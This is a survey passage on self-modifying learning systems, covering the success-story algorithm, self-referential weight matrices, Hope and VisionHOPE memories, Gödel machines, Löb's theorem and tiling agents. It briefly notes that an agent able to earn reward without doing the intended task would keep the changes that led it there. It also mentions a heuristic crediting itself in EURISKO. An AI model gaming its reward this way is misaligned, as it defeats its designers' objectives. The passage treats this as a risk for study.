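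The Q-network got stuck more often than any other agent because it kept returning to misleading corridors where it found no reward to learn from. The researchers built a combined agent, whose self-modifying policy controlled when it used a Q-network and how much it explored. In the difficult mazes, this agent averaged 31 to 36 per cent of the best possible rate over its lifetime, the highest of any agent, though its lead over the Q-network alone was not statistically significant. The self-modifying policy seems more useful for directing a strong learning method than for building one out of simple instructions.

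### What the rule guarantees and what it leaves to chance

After each check, the agent has earned reward faster since each surviving checkpoint than since the one before it. This holds in any environment, regardless of noise or how much the agent can observe. It also holds trivially for an agent that has undone all its changes.

The guarantee concerns only the order of events, not their causes. Suppose rewards arrive at random with a steady average, and the agent makes a change that has no effect. The reward rate afterwards is about as likely to be higher than before as lower, so the change has roughly an even chance of passing its first check. The rule has no safety margin like the one in Wang and colleagues' validation gate. It relies on repeated checks, which a useless change can keep passing only by chance or because later, useful changes raise the reward rate enough.

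A harmful change can also persist because later changes sit above it on the stack. The agent removes changes from the top, so it can't remove an old one without first undoing everything newer. Schmidhuber replies that the agent may still cancel an old change by making a new one with the opposite effect. In his 1994 experiments, the agent hardly ever undid anything older than its ten most recent useful series of changes.

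A good change can fail a check if reward slows for reasons unrelated to the agent, which then has to discover the change again. *cybertronai's ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, an informal reimplementation on a maze of 5 by 5 fields, had this problem whenever the goal moved. Reward dropped at once, and the strict rule undid nearly everything the agent had learned. Its programmers therefore gave each change at least 200 steps before the first test. Over ten runs, the agent then solved 83 per cent of late trials, compared with 70 per cent without the rule and 100 per cent for an agent that started afresh with each goal. This is only weak evidence about the original agents, because the changes came from an ordinary learning algorithm and the maze was very easy to relearn.

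The rule assumes that whatever has worked so far will continue to work. Schmidhuber and colleagues say that it can't ensure a steady rise in reward or lead the agent to the best policy, and that they can't predict how fast an agent will improve. If reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, none of its self-modifications will last long. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine relies on proof instead of past results.

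The agent's scope includes every probability in its policy, so it can change its modification mechanism and, through EndSelfMod, part of the timing of the checks. Its scope does not include the instructions, the lower limit on probabilities, the stack or the comparison of rates. Schmidhuber calls the procedure that runs the checks "unmodifiable", and the reward comes from the environment. The agent can therefore reach Koch's structural regime but not the evaluative one. It also can't credit itself as EURISKO's heuristic did, because no instruction writes to the record of past rewards. However, if it could get reward from its environment without doing the intended task, the rule would keep the changes that led it to do so.

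## Neural networks that rewrite their own weights

Between the evolving programs of 1987 and the self-modifying policies of 1994, Schmidhuber worked on neural networks that change their own weights. These networks have no rule for undoing a bad change, so training has to shape them in advance to make mostly useful ones.

### Addressing one weight at a time

In a design from 1991, one network learns by gradient descent to change the weights of another. The first network's weights are "slow" because only training changes them, and the second network's are "fast" because they change with every input.

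Schmidhuber's self-referential weight matrix of 1993 removes this division. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a recurrent network with special units that can select any one of the network's own weights, read it and change it. A network with N inputs and N outputs has N² weights, numbered from 0 to N² − 1, and it selects a weight by writing that weight's number in binary. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the network has a million weights, so each number takes 20 bits.

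The network also receives errors or rewards as inputs. It can use this feedback to choose which weight to change, and any changed weight may affect how it makes later changes. Ren and colleagues point out that training therefore also optimizes the learning dynamics.

This network has more direct introspective access than most, because it can look up each weight individually. A change that depends on the value it has just read is arguably reflexive in Koch's sense, although the value alone isn't enough to determine what the weight does. The process is slow because the network changes only one weight per step, so changing every weight in the example would take a million steps.

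### Why a network has to reuse its values

Kirsch and Schmidhuber attribute the difficulty to networks having more weights than activations. A layer that connects N units to N others has N² weights but only N activations, so each activation must help determine many weights.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also give a more general argument that covers all of a network's variables, including weights, memory and outputs. If the network updates all of them, each step replaces the old values with the same number of new ones. Suppose there are only two variables, $a$ and $b$, and the new $a$ depends on both. If the new $b$ depends on either of them, it must reuse an old value. Similarly, if every new value in a large network depends on at least one old value, and some depend on several, the network must use some old values more than once. They call this variable sharing. It generalises weight sharing,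 in which an ordinary network uses the same weight in several places.

The 1993 matrix uses the same few units to address its weights one at a time. An outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, is much faster. Two lists of 100 numbers give 10,000 products, one for each weight in a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. But the changes aren't independent, since 200 numbers determine them all and every row is a multiple of the same list. Other designs compute each weight's change from its position in the network, or consist of many small recurrent networks that share weights and exchange messages.

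In *Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values* (Bukatin and Anthony, 2018), neurons exchange vectors instead of single numbers, and one vector can hold an entire matrix. A single neuron can then output as many numbers as the network has weights, which lets the network control its own weight matrix. The network still needs variable sharing, because Kirsch and Schmidhuber's argument is about the total count of numbers, regardless of how many each neuron carries.

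### A matrix that produces its own updates

Irie and colleagues' version from 2022 uses one matrix, $W$, and an outer product. At each step $t$ the matrix receives an input $x_t$ and changes as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_t,\ k_t,\ q_t,\ \beta_t &= W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)\\
\bar v_t &= W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t)\\
v_t &= W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)\\
W_t &= W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)
\end{aligned}
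$$

The function φ typically turns a list into positive numbers that add up to 1, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊗ is the outer product. Line by line:

1. The matrix multiplies the input. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the result has 301 numbers: the output $y$, a key $k$ and a query $q$ of 100 numbers each, and one number β for the learning rate. The matrix therefore has 301 rows and 100 columns.
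2. The key goes back through the same matrix. It determines which part of the matrix will change, and the response $\bar v$ is what that part currently holds.
3. The query also goes back through the matrix, and the response $v$ is the target for the part that the key selected.
4. The matrix moves the stored response towards the target by the fraction σ(β). This is the delta rule.

Suppose φ(k) is one-hot, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. (In practice φ can only come close to this.) The key then selects a single column and leaves the others alone. If an entry in that column holds 0.2, its target is 0.8 and the rate is 0.5, the new value is

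$$0.2 + 0.5\times(0.8-0.2) = 0.5$$

The tracking agent would make the same update with a step size of 0.5, but the matrix produces its own target and step size. A second write with the same target would give 0.65, and further writes would approach 0.8. The additive rule of 1991 doesn't subtract the stored value, so it would give 0.6, then 1.0, and keep growing.

If the query is also one-hot, the target is another column of the matrix, and the write moves the key's column halfway towards it. A key that spreads over several columns changes all of them, so a new write can disturb something stored earlier.

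Each update also changes the rows of the matrix that produce keys, queries and learning rates, so it can affect how the matrix computes the next update. This avoids an endless stack of networks that each program the one below, a problem Irie and colleagues had faced when they used another network to program the slow weights.

Substituting the second and third lines into the fourth shows a limit that the list of modifiable parts conceals:

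$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left[\,I + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(\phi(q_t)-\phi(k_t)\big)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}\right]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Each write multiplies the old matrix by the expression in brackets, so any row of zeros, or a whole matrix of them, stays at zero whatever the input. If the row that produces β starts at zero, the learning rate stays at 0.5. The update applies to every weight, but the values the matrix can reach depend on its starting values.

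Gradient descent adjusts only the layer's initial matrix, $W_0$, by tracing errors back through the sequence of writes. The matrix resets to $W_0$ for each new sequence or episode. In Schaul's terms, only $W_0$ is learned, and the changes the matrix makes to itself are transient. They count as self-modification only on the timescale of a single episode. The functions φ and σ and the update equations never change.

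### Results from 2022

Irie and colleagues mainly compared their matrix with the DeltaNet, which has separate slow and fast weights. In the first tests, each network saw a few labelled images from five unfamiliar classes and then had to classify a new image. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, or Mini-ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs. In a harder version, the stream of images switched from one collection to the other partway through, and the network received each correct label one step late.

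| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Stream: Omniglot before the switch | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Stream: Mini-ImageNet after the switch | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Stream: Mini-ImageNet before the switch | 50.7% | 53.5% |
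| Stream: Omniglot after the switch | 92.2% | 92.9% |

On a single task, the two networks performed about equally. The self-referential one had fewer parameters on Mini-ImageNet (3.6 million, compared with 5.5 million). A method designed for this kind of task did better than both, with an accuracy of 53.8 per cent when given one example and 67.1 per cent when given five.

Irie and colleagues take the results with the switch as evidence of rapid adaptation, but the Mini-ImageNet results give some reason for doubt. The matrix led by 2.9 points after a switch and 2.8 points before one, so adapting to the switch can hardly explain the lead. Perhaps a network that can change how it learns copes better with training on two very different collections. On Omniglot, the matrix's lead did grow after a switch, from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

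They also trained agents on six video games from ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically. Each agent learned all six games together. The scores are normalised and averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-referential matrix, modification disabled | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Self-referential matrix, reset every 50 steps | 28.5 | 16.1 |
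| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Disabling self-modification lowered the score on new levels by almost five points, and frequent resets lowered it by nearly as much, so the benefit depended on changes that built up over an episode. The self-referential agent scored only 1.4 points higher than the DeltaNet, less than the standard deviation of either score. Changing some weights during play evidently helped, but the experiment doesn't show that the network needed to change all of them. The self-referential agent was also slower, at 1,700 steps per second compared with 2,300 for the DeltaNet.

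Results from the game Bigfish suggest that self-modification is most useful when agents train on several games. Agents trained only on Bigfish did about equally well with and without it. Agents trained on all six games scored 9.0 on new Bigfish levels with self-modification and 4.7 without it. However, the DeltaNet scored 7.8, so it also gained most of this advantage.

The agents' learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could range from 0 to 1. Irie and colleagues caution that the narrow range is hard to interpret because the size of a weight change also depends on the keys and queries. They add that nothing guarantees that, in the long run, the network's changes will preserve the objective it was trained for.

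### Doing without the outer optimizer

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove gradient descent as well. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts from a self-referential network with random weights and builds up a collection of variants:

1. Choose a variant from the collection. The higher its average reward so far, the likelier the choice.
2. Run it in the environment for a certain number of steps, during which it changes its own weights.
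3. Add the changed network to the collection and return to the first step.

Better-performing variants get more running time and leave more descendants. To limit storage, the method sorts recent variants into bins by performance and chooses from the better bins exponentially more often. The bins also prevent many poor variants from outweighing a few good ones. Unlike the success-story algorithm, the method never restores old weights. A network that damages itself gets little running time, while its undamaged ancestor may run again.

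The first test was a two-armed bandit, in which one lever always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave nothing. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the network always chose the rewarded lever. Hill climbing, which replaced self-modifications with random changes of a tuned size, did just as well. When the levers swapped rewards at random intervals, the network learned to change its choice, but only if it received the reward as an input.

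The self-modifying network did better than hill climbing on Cartpole, a task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It improved faster and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that the method had selected good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. This is plausible, because a network that makes harmful changes tends to have poor descendants. But a network could also beat hill climbing with fixed-size noise just by making changes of a more suitable size at each stage.

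The comparison with hill climbing doesn't separate learning from meta-learning. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) defines learning as raising an agent's reward over time, and meta-learning as increasing the rate at which it rises. Based on this definition, one could test for meta-learning more strictly by giving an early and a late variant the same policy and checking whether the late one improves it faster.

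Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method should count as a minimal optimizer. The network determines how its own weights change, which is usually the optimizer's role, but a fixed rule outside the network still decides which networks run, using rewards from the environment. The method therefore resembles an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates produce their own mutations, and it seems fair to call that an optimizer.

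### Hope and its five memories

More recent work again uses gradient descent to learn the starting weights, and applies self-modification to larger models. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) starts from a limitation of the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer computes each token's key, value and query with matrices that stay fixed after training. In the first layer, a word in a given position therefore gets the same key regardless of the surrounding text.

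Their model, Hope, replaces most of these fixed matrices with small networks, called memories, that change as the model reads. The main memory stores content. Four others produce the key $k$, the value $v$, the learning rate η, and a retention factor α, which determines how much of the old content survives an update. Each of the five also turns the value into a target of its own. In the simplest case, where a memory is a matrix $M$, the update is

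$$
\hat v_t = M_{t-1}v_t, \qquad
M_t = M_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) - \eta_t\left(M_{t-1}k_t-\hat v_t\right)k_t^{\top}
$$

The last term is a delta-rule write, as in the 2022 matrix, except that the memory produces the target from the value instead of the query. The term in the first pair of brackets makes old content fade, especially content stored under the current key.

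Earlier self-referential networks were slow to train because each step depended on the weights from the step before. Hope reads text in chunks and computes all the keys, values and learning rates for a chunk from the state of its memories at the end of the previous chunk, so training can process many tokens in parallel. Even so, Hope matched the 2022 matrix's perfect scores on parity and similar tasks.

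A chain of ordinary network blocks follows these memories. An optimizer updates the blocks at different intervals so that some retain information longer than others. Behrouz and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it or holding it fixed after training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version of Hope | Perplexity | Accuracy on reasoning tests |
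|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Key projection fixed | 13.77 | 56.9% |
| Value projection fixed | 13.90 | 55.1% |
| Query projection fixed | 12.19 | 57.4% |
| No blocks with different update intervals | 13.04 | 57.3% |

Adaptive keys and values clearly helped, but an adaptive query made little difference. It is unclear whether the main design has an adaptive query, because the paper's text describes the query projection as the only one that does not adapt, while the table lists fixing it as a change from the complete model.

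All of Hope's memories use the same update rule to reduce the same squared error at every step, and Hope cannot change the rule or the error measure. Ordinary training sets the memories' starting states. In Koch's terms, Hope can reach the structural regime, because it changes the learning rate and the projections that determine later updates, but it cannot change the criterion.

With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of language and reasoning tests. Titans, an earlier model with an adaptive memory, averaged 56.8 per cent, and a Transformer averaged 53.4 per cent. But the Transformer was far better at some kinds of lookup. In a test of finding the right one of several keys in a text of 16,000 tokens, the Transformer scored 61.4 per cent and Hope scored 14.8 per cent.

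To test whether models could learn new categories of text without forgetting old ones, Behrouz and colleagues gave the network blocks of existing Llama-3 models different update intervals, but did not add the self-modifying memories. The paper's results on this task are therefore weaker evidence for self-modification than they may appear.

### Keeping the changes under control

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, applied the same kind of update to images and found that training became unstable. The reason is visible once the target is written out in the update for a memory:

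$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top} - \eta_t (k_t-v_t)\,k_t^{\top}\right]$$

If the memory is a single number, with $k=1$, $v=-1$, α = 0.9 and η = 1, the expression in brackets is 0.9 − 1 − 2 = −2.1, so the memory more than doubles in size at each step. If nothing else changed, it would be over 1,600 times as large after ten steps. In the full model, the memories also produce the next key, value and learning rate, so growth in one can cause growth in the others.

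Peng and colleagues cap the learning rate so that the size of the last term stays below 1 − α. In the example, this reduces η to about 0.05, and the expression in brackets becomes 0.75. A second limit applies to the other two terms. They prove that with both limits in place, no memory can grow in overall size from one step to the next. Training failed without the first limit. Removing the second did not affect accuracy, perhaps because it rarely took effect.

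Self-modification improved accuracy modestly. The test model classified 82.3 per cent of images correctly when all five memories could change, and 81.7 per cent when only the content memory could change and the key, value, learning-rate and retention memories kept their trained values. Scanning the image in four directions instead of one improved accuracy by a similar amount, 0.7 points. The query projection is fixed in this model, and all the memories return to their starting values for each new image.

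The expression in brackets in the equation is the same for all five memories, so each memory always equals its starting value multiplied by one shared matrix. The model could therefore keep its trained weights fixed and store only that matrix, which makes it an example of the equivalence between self-reference and memory.

Networks that copy themselves have had a similar problem. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) describes Chang and Lipson's Neural Network Quine (2018), which predicts its own weights. After some generations, such networks lost the ability to do their other tasks because they copied themselves imperfectly. They became stable when part of their weights was copied exactly and they generated only the rest.

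*AutoHebb* (2026) proves that the weights its network changes while running eventually settle. No update can increase the overall size of the weights. Near the limit, any recurring update that would still move the weights away from it would shrink them by at least a fixed amount. That would take them below the size they are converging to, which is impossible. The weights therefore cannot grow without limit, as an uncapped memory can, but once they have settled, the updates that keep recurring no longer change them.

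## The Gödel machine and changes that must be proved useful

The success-story algorithm keeps a change if rewards have come faster since, and self-modifying networks rely on earlier training to make their changes useful. Either kind of agent can adopt a harmful change and discover the harm only later, or never. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will be useful. On this condition, the program can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

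### The solver, the searcher and the axioms

The machine's initial software consists of two programs that run side by side. The solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even a tracking agent with a fixed step size α. The proof searcher looks for rewrites that it can prove useful.

Every proof starts from axioms, which the software also contains. Schmidhuber lists six kinds. For a tracking agent, they might be as follows:

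| Subject of the axioms | Content for a tracking agent |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory from one clock cycle to the next |
| Rewards and costs | Each observation brings a reward of minus its squared gap from the estimate |
| Environment | The number drifts with variance 0.5, and the observations have noise of variance 1 |
| Mathematics | The usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling |
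| Initial state | The machine's own software, as it was at the first step |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

The software can contain a full description of itself for the reason that a quine can print its own source.

The searcher can also use the machine's current state, through an instruction that reads part of the memory and adds the contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 produces the theorem that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555. The delay allows time to check that the bits are readable and to read the clock. If the bits would change during the reading, the instruction does nothing, although the machine may still be able to deduce their values from its code. The Gödel machine therefore has unusually wide introspective access, and its changes are reflexive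 in Koch's sense because a description of the code helps cause each one.

### The target theorem

Before any rewrite, the machine must prove a target theorem. Suppose the searcher has written a program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. Let $s$ be the machine's state, and let the bit $b$ be 1 if the machine hands control to *switchprog* at time $t_1$ and 0 if it carries on as before. With $u$ for the expected total reward from then on, the target theorem is

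$$u\big[s(t_1),\ b=1\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1),\ b=0\big]$$

Carrying on as before includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already reflects every better rewrite that the searcher would find later. The left-hand side likewise reflects every change that the new program would later make.

Suppose the machine has 900,000 steps left and its solver earns 0.5 per step. A rewrite would install a solver that earns 0.6. If the searcher keeps running, it will eventually find a solver that earns 0.9. The table shows the total reward in each case, ignoring the time a switch takes.

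| When the searcher would find the best solver | Carry on | Switch and delete the searcher | Switch and keep the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 200,000 steps | 730,000 | 540,000 | 750,000 |
| After 800,000 steps | 490,000 | 540,000 | 570,000 |

A rule that compared only the two solvers, 0.6 against 0.5, would accept the rewrite in all four cases. When the rewrite deletes a fast searcher, the target theorem is false because the machine would lose more than it gained.

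In Schmidhuber's view, the Gödel machine combines all levels of learning into one. A proof of the target theorem covers a change's effects on all later changes, so the machine doesn't need a separate level to judge how it modifies itself, as his 1987 meta-evolution did.

### One rewrite from proposal to switch

Suppose the solver is a tracking agent with an α of 0.1. By the earlier formula, its long-run squared error is 2.68, and an α of 0.5 would lower it to 1.00. If the noise and the drift are normally distributed, no method of any kind can get below 1.00 with these observations. A rewrite could then happen as follows:

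1. The searcher tries out proof techniques, which are short programs that write proofs. It uses a form of Levin search, so more probable techniques get more time.
2. One technique writes a *switchprog* that changes α to 0.5 and deletes the proof searcher.
3. The technique builds a proof line by line. It can add only axioms, readings of the memory, and theorems that follow from earlier lines, so every line is valid.
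4. The proof compares the two options. After the switch, the error exceeds 1.00 by about 0.56 in total while the estimate settles. If the machine carries on, the very next update leaves an excess of 1.68. No later rewrite could make up for this, because none can push the error below 1.00.
5. The technique calls an instruction named *check*, which tests whether the last line is a target theorem and whether there is still enough time before $t_1$.
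6. If so, *check* sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*, which overwrites the old code.

The theorem specifies the time $t_1$ because it is about the machine's state at that moment, and a proof found after $t_1$ is useless.

The design allows a self-improving machine to delete the searcher that improves it. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment in which the best policy is to repeat one action forever, as quickly as possible. The deletion is risky if the axioms are wrong. If the drift slowed down, for example, the tracking agent's α would be too high, and the agent would have no searcher to find a better value.

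### What "globally optimal" is relative to

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem covers any utility function that can be stated formally, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. When the machine changes itself after proving a target theorem, starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This holds because if waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

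The theorem does not guarantee the best possible program. In the second row of the table above, switching to a solver that earns 0.6 while keeping the searcher counts as globally optimal, even though a solver that earns 0.9 exists. The slower the initial searcher, the less a rewrite needs to achieve to be better than waiting.

The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than consistency. Consistency ensures that the machine cannot prove both a statement and its negation, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the axioms give the noise variance as 0.01 when it is 1. The machine could then prove that an α of about 0.98 is best, and its actual error would be 1.46 instead of 1.00. Schmidhuber grants that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to work with statements that are true only with a certain probability.

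The utility function matters as much as the axioms. A Gödel machine that computed its utility from limited data, as Wang and colleagues' agents do, could prove that a change was useful and still perform worse on new data. If its utility were expected reward under true axioms, the proof requirement would rule out this kind of overfitting.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a switch will ever happen. A machine that proves no target theorem runs its initial solver for its entire lifetime and also spends computation on the search.

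### What stays fixed

*Switchprog* can rewrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms and the *check* instruction. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the machine has first proved that the replacement is better according to the present one. A function that assigned enormous but spurious rewards would fail this test. The machine resembles the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues in this respect, and Koch's evaluative lock applies to it because any new criterion must be judged by the old one.

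The fixed parts are the rule by which the hardware moves from one state to the next, the clock, and the memory area that receives inputs, including rewards. Apart from these, the machine is fully self-referential. Even the hardware is fixed only relative to the software. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that proves it is worth spending ten of them building a faster computer.

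The Gödel machine can rewrite its own acceptance rule, so nothing outside the machine protects that rule. To remove it, the machine would first have to prove that it would do better over its whole future without requiring proofs. Under Wang and colleagues' two gates, by contrast, an edit can remove the gates just because it also improves the next predictor.

### Useful changes that the machine cannot prove

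Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some useful changes, however much computing power it has.

There is no general method for recognising improvements, either. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its performance reaches a given level, as long as some programs reach it and others do not. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out deciding any such question about what programs compute. For example, a tracking agent with an α of 0.5 could also run an unrelated program in the background and report zero forever if that program ever stops. In the long run, this agent beats one with an α of 0.1 only if the unrelated program never stops. A procedure that could always determine which agent is better could also determine whether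 any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

Schmidhuber replies that the Gödel machine does not need to decide every case, because it acts on the improvements it can prove and ignores the rest. He adds that Rice's theorem is about infinite domains, whereas a real machine experiences a limited number of events. This second reply helps less than it seems to. With a finite life, one could in principle settle the question by simulating each version to the end, but he points out that fully testing one version would take a whole lifetime. The machine therefore needs proofs, which can predict the result of a test it has no time to run.

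He also argues that people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. This is less convincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes that have done well in tests, without proof. They sometimes make mistakes, but they also get improvements that a Gödel machine would have to pass up.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid the undecidability in their own design by judging each program on a simulation with a limited number of steps, which misses any harm that appears later. They accept that such a program is not globally optimal and can only approach global optimality as the simulations get longer.

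### When the search takes too long

The initial proof searcher is optimal in a limited sense. If a technique $w$ has probability $P(w)$ and needs $f(k)$ steps to prove a theorem of difficulty $k$, the search takes at most on the order of

$$\frac{f(k)}{P(w)}$$

steps. The factor $1/P(w)$ stays the same as the theorems get harder, so computer scientists leave it out when they compare how the running times of algorithms grow. It can still be huge. If there are 50 possible instructions, a technique of ten instructions has a probability of $50^{-10}$, and the factor is about $10^{17}$. A technique that runs for 1,000 steps could then take $10^{20}$ steps to find. At a billion steps per second, that is about 3,000 years.

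Marcus Hutter had already designed general problem solvers with fixed proof searchers. Schmidhuber says the constant factors in such methods are typically far above $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine can reduce its own constant factors by rewriting its searcher, but the slow original searcher has to find the first such rewrite and may not do so within the machine's lifetime. Meanwhile, the search takes resources from the solver, much as the tuning machinery took them from the tracking agent.

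Some target theorems have short proofs. Suppose the initial solver is Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, which examines all proofs up to a certain length before it first acts. If the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, there is a short proof that it should stop this preparation and start pressing.

Limited rewrites are also often easier to justify than complete ones. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to find the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later. This example uses a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the change not make things worse.

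Designers could speed up a practical Gödel machine by adding useful theorems to its axioms, so that the proof searcher would not have to prove them. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems to choose.

### Löb's theorem

If the proof searcher survives a rewrite, it will base later changes on proofs from the machine's axioms, so the value of the present rewrite depends partly on whether those proofs can be trusted. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that whatever its own axioms prove is true, which is the obvious premise for trusting those proofs.

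Let $A$ be the axiom system, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $A$ proves $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } A \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } A \text{ proves } \varphi$$

So $A$ can establish that its proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement. If $A$ could do this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that $A$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ and goes on as follows:

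1. Self-reference provides a sentence ψ that is equivalent, within $A$, to "if $A$ proves ψ, then φ".
2. Suppose $A$ proves ψ. Then it also proves "if $A$ proves ψ, then φ", and it can verify that it has proved ψ. Together these give φ. This reasoning can be carried out within $A$, so $A$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
3. With the assumption, $A$ therefore proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
4. But that is the sentence equivalent to ψ, so $A$ proves ψ.
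5. It can verify this as well, so it proves $\Box\psi$ and, by step 3, φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build their own successors. An agent "tiles" if it approves building very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve building more, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent trusts a successor with the same axioms if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

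Suppose an agent takes an action only if $A$ proves that the action will achieve its goal, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will take only actions that $A$ proves will achieve the goal. But to approve the successor, it must prove that those actions will achieve the goal, which requires the premise that Löb's theorem rules out. If the successor had only three possible actions, the agent could check each one itself, but people build a more capable successor so that it can find actions its predecessor never considered. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

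The obstacle makes some rewrites of a Gödel machine harder to prove useful than others. The tracking agent's rewrite avoided it by deleting the searcher, which left no later changes to reason about. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. But a faster searcher makes each later change happen sooner, which helps only if those changes are good. Unless the machine can show this in some other way, it has to rely on the soundness of its own axioms. In reply to a similar worry, Schmidhuber says that the machine makes its first change only if it has proved the change useful for all later ones. This protects the machine from bad changes, but Löb's theorem suggests that it will often be unable to produce the required proof.

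### Partial ways around the obstacle

One approach uses a series of axiom systems. The system $A_1$ consists of $A$ plus the axiom that everything $A$ proves is true, $A_2$ adds the same guarantee for $A_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $A_{100}$ can trust a successor that reasons in $A_{99}$. But after a hundred generations, the latest agent reasons in $A$ and cannot approve another successor of its kind.

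Complete trust in successors leads to the opposite failure, the procrastination paradox described by Fallenstein and Soares. Suppose the goal is for some agent in the series to press a button at some time. The first agent can press it today or leave it to its successor. It reasons that the successor will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, and that whatever the successor proves is true, so leaving the button alone seems safe. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

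Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better way out. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.

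A designer can also prevent the agent from modifying its proof checker. The designer then vouches for the checker, so the agent does not have to. The agent can still become much more capable, but it cannot improve the logic it uses to judge its own changes, an ability the Gödel machine was meant to provide.

### Introspective programs and the equivalence claim

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang claim that their introspective programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine. An introspective program obtains its own source, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor, which then does the same. In this form it judges a change by a limited simulation, without requiring a proof, so it is not a Gödel machine.

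The two become equivalent only after three changes. A proof checker that looks for target theorems replaces the evaluator, a proof searcher replaces the part that writes successors, and the program receives a Gödel machine's axioms and utility function as data. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang then show that each such program has a matching Gödel machine, and vice versa, where matching means that both start with the same code, make the same sequence of rewrites, and behave identically towards the environment between rewrites. They conclude that the optimality theorem carries over.

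Much of this is true by construction, because the modified program accepts a rewrite under exactly the same condition as a Gödel machine. The result shows that one can build a Gödel machine around a program that simulates itself, but not that introspection leads to provably optimal changes, since the guarantee of optimality comes from the proof checker.

The match also leaves out the time that simulation takes, because only the simulated machine's clock cycles are counted. A physical program that needed ten real steps to simulate one step of itself would fall behind a Gödel machine in any environment that runs in real time.

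Another claim is that every successor remains an introspective program. This holds for rewrites that leave the program's core intact, and a series of rewrites counts as "viable" only if each version before the last is introspective. A Gödel machine has no such restriction. For example, the tracking agent that deletes its searcher ends the process with a single rewrite.

### Attempts to build one

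Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on the foundations for implementing a Gödel machine in papers published in 2011 and 2012. They built a virtual machine for self-referential code, in which a program can inspect and change its own execution much as in 3-Lisp, and compared ways of organising the proof search. The papers do not demonstrate a machine that proved a rewrite of itself would be useful and then carried it out on a realistic task.

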